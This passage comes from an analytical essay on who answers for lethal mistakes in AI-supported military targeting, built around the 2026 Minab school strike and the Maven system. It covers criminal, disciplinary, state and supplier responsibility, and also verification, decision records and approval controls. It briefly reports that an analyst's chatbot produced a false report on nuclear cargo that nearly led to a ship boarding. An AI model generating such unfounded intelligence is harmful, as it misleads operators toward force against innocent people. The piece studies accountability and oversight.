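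The frigate could share the craft's position at once and mark its identity as "unknown" until someone has looked at the image. The warning that the craft may be armed would then reach other ships a few minutes later. Those ships would need to know why the identity was missing. Otherwise they might assume the worst about an "unknown" contact, as the Gettysburg's crew did.

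## Who answers when machine-supported information was wrong

Suppose the scout's track wrongly labels a trawler an "armed attack craft", and the captain of a distant ship receives the track over Link 16, fires on the trawler and kills its crew. The captain gave the order, but engineers, testers and the frigate's staff all helped to put that label on the display. Investigators would have to work out what each of them did and had a duty to do.

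### The people behind a label

| Person or body | What they control | What they can be held to |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor operator | The scout and its camera | Reporting faults and passing on doubts |
| Data owner | Records of known vessels, sites and targets | Dating entries and getting corrections to users |
| Software supplier | What the software does and how the manual describes it | Meeting the contract and disclosing known limits |
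| Tester | The trials | Reporting what the trials left out |
| Analyst | The interpretation of the evidence | Separating what someone saw from what someone inferred |
| Commander | The decision to act and the staff's procedures | Feasible verification, and stopping an attack when the target proves civilian |

The commander's duties come from targeting law, the supplier's from its contract, and the tester's mostly from internal policy. A supplier can therefore break its contract without committing a crime, and a tester can write a misleading report without breaching either law or contract.

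Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, argues that under American doctrine the targeting officers, the military lawyers and the approving commander share responsibility for verifying a target, even when an intelligence agency supplied the data.

Sharing a duty can also make it hard to hold anyone to it. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, uses the term "accountability gap" for cases where it is unclear who is responsible for an outcome, which can happen when many small errors combine.

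### The Minab school strike

The American strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 involved most of the people in the table. The school was a fixed target on a list and no sensor was following it, so the case shows little about detection or tracking, but a good deal about trusting information that software has combined from several sources.

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and the school gained three public entrances. The building work ended in about 2017, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also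 had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as military. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on data entered by hand, and its automated replacement is years late.

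Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the current version of Maven, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture, then helps staff choose a unit and weapon for each target. Staff put the Minab entry into Maven with other candidate targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

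Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some of Central Command's staff relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey says it is unclear why they thought it would.

Other checks were weak too. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to confirm each one. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site before launch. The Decoder describes an optional procedure, target vetting, that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used the procedure.

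The missiles struck during morning lessons. According to Just Security, three hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and telephoned their parents, and the second hit that room. Torpey counts only two missiles.

The death tolls also differ. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, but there is no final count (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives 156 from the city's prosecutor and 157, including 123 children, from independent investigators. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026) puts the toll at 175 or more.

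The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Lawfare reports that a general from outside the chain of command leads it, and an unnamed official said its task was to find out "how this mistake happened". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's report that a separate intelligence review had been delayed. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the main report had been nearly complete for months. Until it is published, the account of Maven's role rests on unnamed sources.

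### Human error and reliance on Maven

The first detailed accounts blamed people. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school, according to former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. These sources said the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while a compound like this one would come from a list people had compiled over decades. Klare quotes a New York Times report from the same month in which officials thought the error "unlikely to have been the result of new technology".

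These accounts are compatible with the later one. The entry was wrong years before anyone loaded it into Maven, so the software did not create the error, but staff may have failed to catch it because they thought Maven would. Just Security had similarly suggested in March that such a system might give an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

Albergotti's sources also said that reviewers who noticed something odd about a target would normally ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. That check might have worked, but a reviewer looking at an old image of a military base would see nothing odd and have no reason to ask for it.

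If the officials are right, the staff seem to have misunderstood what Maven did, which is a slightly different problem from automation bias. The crew of the Gettysburg made a similar mistake in believing that their IFF was working. A note in the manual or on the screen that Maven did not check the age of its sources would help more than telling people to be more sceptical of AI.

### Criminal liability, discipline and state responsibility

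A wrongful strike can have three kinds of legal consequence, each with its own test.

| | Criminal liability | Military discipline | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | An individual | A member of the armed forces | The state |
| What an accuser must show | A prohibited act and a guilty state of mind | A known duty and a failure to perform it | A breach of international law by the state's forces or agencies |
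| Usual result | Prison | Reprimand, loss of command or court-martial | Reparations |

The dispute over criminal liability for Minab is mainly about state of mind. Just Security argued in March that a war crimes case was unlikely to succeed under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known the building was a school. The United States is not a party to the treaty, and its own war crimes law exempts collateral damage and lawful attacks.

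On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission was harsher, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It held that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the United States had "acted wilfully", with recklessness as the mental element (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). Recklessness means knowing of a substantial risk and going ahead anyway.

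According to both analyses, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but the analyses differ on whether awareness of a risk is enough for a war crime. Courts have not settled on one answer. In the Galić case in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence, a wider test than the one drawn from the Rome Statute in the Just Security analysis.

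Even on the wider test, a prosecutor would need to prove that a particular person knew of the risk. This is harder than accusing a state, as the mission did. The 2019 note is poor evidence against a commander who never received it. There may be other evidence. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports a further finding that the United States relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, though most other accounts do not mention this. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case. The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them.

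In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* whether the available evidence showed a violation of the law of war. They left American accountability to a separate article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Treating the two questions separately is sensible because a state can break the law of war without any individual having committed a crime.

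Command responsibility is a form of criminal liability for the crimes of subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if:

- the commander had effective control of the forces;
- those forces committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly;
- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or about to; and
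- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation.

Just Security states the third element more strictly, requiring that the commander knew or "consciously disregarded" clear information. The statute uses that wording for civilian superiors. Just Security may still be right that the article probably does not fit Minab, because the second element requires a crime by subordinates. If the analysts and targeting officers made honest mistakes, they committed no crime.

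Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A classifier cannot commit a crime, so a captain does not acquire command responsibility for its mistakes. A captain who fires on a misidentified trawler is directly responsible for that decision. An admiral might have command responsibility for captains who keep firing on unverified labels, but only if their shots were crimes and the admiral knew or should have known about them.

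According to Just Security, discipline is a more realistic route. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can punish dereliction of duty. Prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but they do not have to show that anyone meant to hit a school.

Article 92 still requires a particular person with a particular duty. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 may have done everything the job required. The missing step was transferring the note from one system to the other, and if nobody had that duty, nobody was derelict. The article also generally applies only to military personnel, so it would not normally cover a supplier's engineers.

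State responsibility avoids the difficulty of deciding whether the analyst, the database manager or the commander was most at fault. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation when they break the rules. The accuser still has to prove a breach, and the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military satisfies the rule against attacking civilian objects. Just Security argues, however, that failing to take feasible steps to verify the target is a separate breach. States must also investigate credible allegations of war crimes by their own forces, whether or not they admit responsibility.

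### What the supplier and the data owner owe

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information that goes into Maven.

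This is a reasonable division of labour. Palantir did not classify the building and has no satellites over Iran to check it. But a supplier knows what its software does and does not check, often better than the customer does. If Palantir's trainers or sales staff led users to expect warnings about outdated records, the company would bear some of the blame. If users assumed on their own that they would get warnings, most of the blame would fall on whoever trained them. The published accounts do not establish which happened.

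American law gives suppliers a reason to disclose such limits. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A supplier that knew its classifier failed in fog and kept quiet would find it harder to use this defence.

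After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This shows that such checks were technically possible, but it does not prove that leaving them out earlier was negligent.

The company pointed to the data, but the DIA, as owner of the target database, had more control over the mistake. When Bloomberg asked about the database's flaws, a DIA spokesperson pointed to the thorough analysis done by assigned analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, put the duty on the command, telling the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

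A navy can prevent some of this by deciding before a patrol who is responsible for each part of a track. The supplier might be responsible for the classifier's error rates, the fleet's intelligence staff for the library of vessel types, and the frigate for the track itself. Each would have to pass on corrections. If the helicopter crew sees nets on a supposed attack craft, someone on the frigate should have the specific job of telling every ship that received the label.

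### Using AI to check intelligence

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The software now reassesses the underlying intelligence, flags anomalies and helps analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command has added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but there is no published figure for how many they miss.

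Their value depends largely on whether the AI check uses evidence that the original record lacked. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 outdated entries. Careful reviewers find 50% of them, while reviewers who assume the software has already checked the list find only 10%. An AI check that rereads the old records finds 20%, and one that uses current images and public maps finds 80%. If the reviewers' misses and the software's misses are unrelated, the following numbers of outdated entries remain.

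| What the software does | Careful reviewers | Reviewers who rely on the software |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 18 |
| Rereads the old records | 8 | About 14 |
| Uses current images and public maps | 2 | About 4 |

The top right-hand cell resembles what officials described at Minab, where staff relied on a check that the software did not make. The cell below it is also worse than careful reviewers with no AI check. Even these figures overstate how well the weaker check works, because software and people who look at the same seven-year-old image will probably miss the same things.

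An AI check based on current images and public maps is much more independent, but an enemy can influence public information, for example by labeling a missile depot as a school on an online map. The check should therefore send contradictions to a person rather than resolve them automatically.

AI can also introduce its own errors. Torpey describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot produced a false report that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components for Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. For the frigate, a language model's summary of intelligence on the fast craft would be weak corroboration of the scout's label if that label had been part of the model's input.

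The Yeshiva World reports that Maven, even with its new functions, cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself. That is probably wise, since software should not rewrite intelligence records without review. But if nobody copies Maven's warnings into the databases, anyone using a different tool will still see the old entry, as commanders did after the analyst's note in 2019.

### What a decision record has to hold

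To find out why the distant captain fired on the trawler, investigators would need to reconstruct the track from the camera to the order.

| What to keep | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, with the time of capture | Whether the label was wrong from the start |
| Software version, thresholds and settings | Whether the same software gives the same label again |
| Track history, including changes of number, label and reporting unit | Whether a correct label moved to the wrong boat |
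| What each officer's screen showed, and which track the officer selected | Whether a warning or the label's age was visible |
| Who approved the shot, when, and what they were told | Whether anyone's doubts reached the captain |

Most of this is already possible. The scout records 300 gigabytes a day, or about 4 gigabytes every 20 minutes, so it could easily keep everything from the period around each "armed" label. It should also send the cropped image to the frigate, in case the scout sinks. The equipment on both vessels needs synchronised clocks so that investigators can tell whether a correction arrived before or after the shot.

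When forces keep records, they are most likely to leave out what the screen showed. The Vincennes tapes, for example, did not record what the captain and his senior officers had selected on their displays. For Minab, a useful record would show whether Maven displayed the age of the imagery, whether anyone asked for target vetting, and when each missile was released. Just Security calls for investigators to establish whether staff knew the result of the first strike before the later missiles were released, because that affects whether staff could have stopped them.

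A full record can make a decision look worse than it was, because investigators have time to read every database, while the captain had one display and a few minutes. The record should therefore separate what the captain was shown from what the navy held elsewhere. The latter matters mainly for judging the people who ran the databases and the state that employed them.

Even when a record is kept, outsiders also may not see it. Shalev reports that the UN investigators wrote to Washington three times about Minab and got no reply. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, wants Congress to require that, when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system be suspended in comparable missions and the data and approvals be independently reviewed. The government would also have to explain the system's role in public. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies,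 which stop releasing new features when a service fails more often than an agreed limit.

An enemy could fake evidence of civilian deaths to get a useful system suspended. Limiting the suspension would reduce the damage. After a mistaken shot at a trawler, for example, the navy could stop using the scout's labels in decisions to fire but keep using them for other purposes.

### Approval buttons and named commanders

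On 16 September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that a person supervising several AI systems may not recognise a wrong recommendation in time to stop it, and often lacks the information or ability to challenge it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She pointed to Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes.

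The Pentagon stresses that commanders, not Maven, decide on strikes. When one commander must answer for a strike, investigators know where to start, and the commander has a reason to demand better evidence beforehand. If everyone who handled the data shared responsibility equally, each could blame someone else.

Minab suggests that both views are partly right. Investigators would know from a commander's name on the approval whom to question first, but the name would not show that the commander could have discovered the mistake. If one officer had approved 1,000 targets over 24 hours, that officer would have had about 86 seconds for each. The approvals were probably spread over more people and a longer period, but even an hour at the display would not have revealed a note stored in an unconnected system.

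A commander who lacked control over one approval may still have controlled the conditions under which it was given. Whoever decided how many targets to hit on the first day and whether vetting would be compulsory can answer for those choices. If the frigate's captain had only two minutes and a display that hid the label's age, investigators should likewise spend more time on the people who bought and approved the display.

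A navy can test whether its approval step gives officers real control. In an exercise, testers could slip 40 false "armed" labels and 40 correct ones into an officer's queue. Suppose the officer rejects 34 of the false labels and 4 of the correct ones. This officer's approval would raise the chance that a flagged craft is armed from 27% to about 69%. If the officer rejected only 2 of the false labels and none of the correct ones, approval would raise it to 28%.
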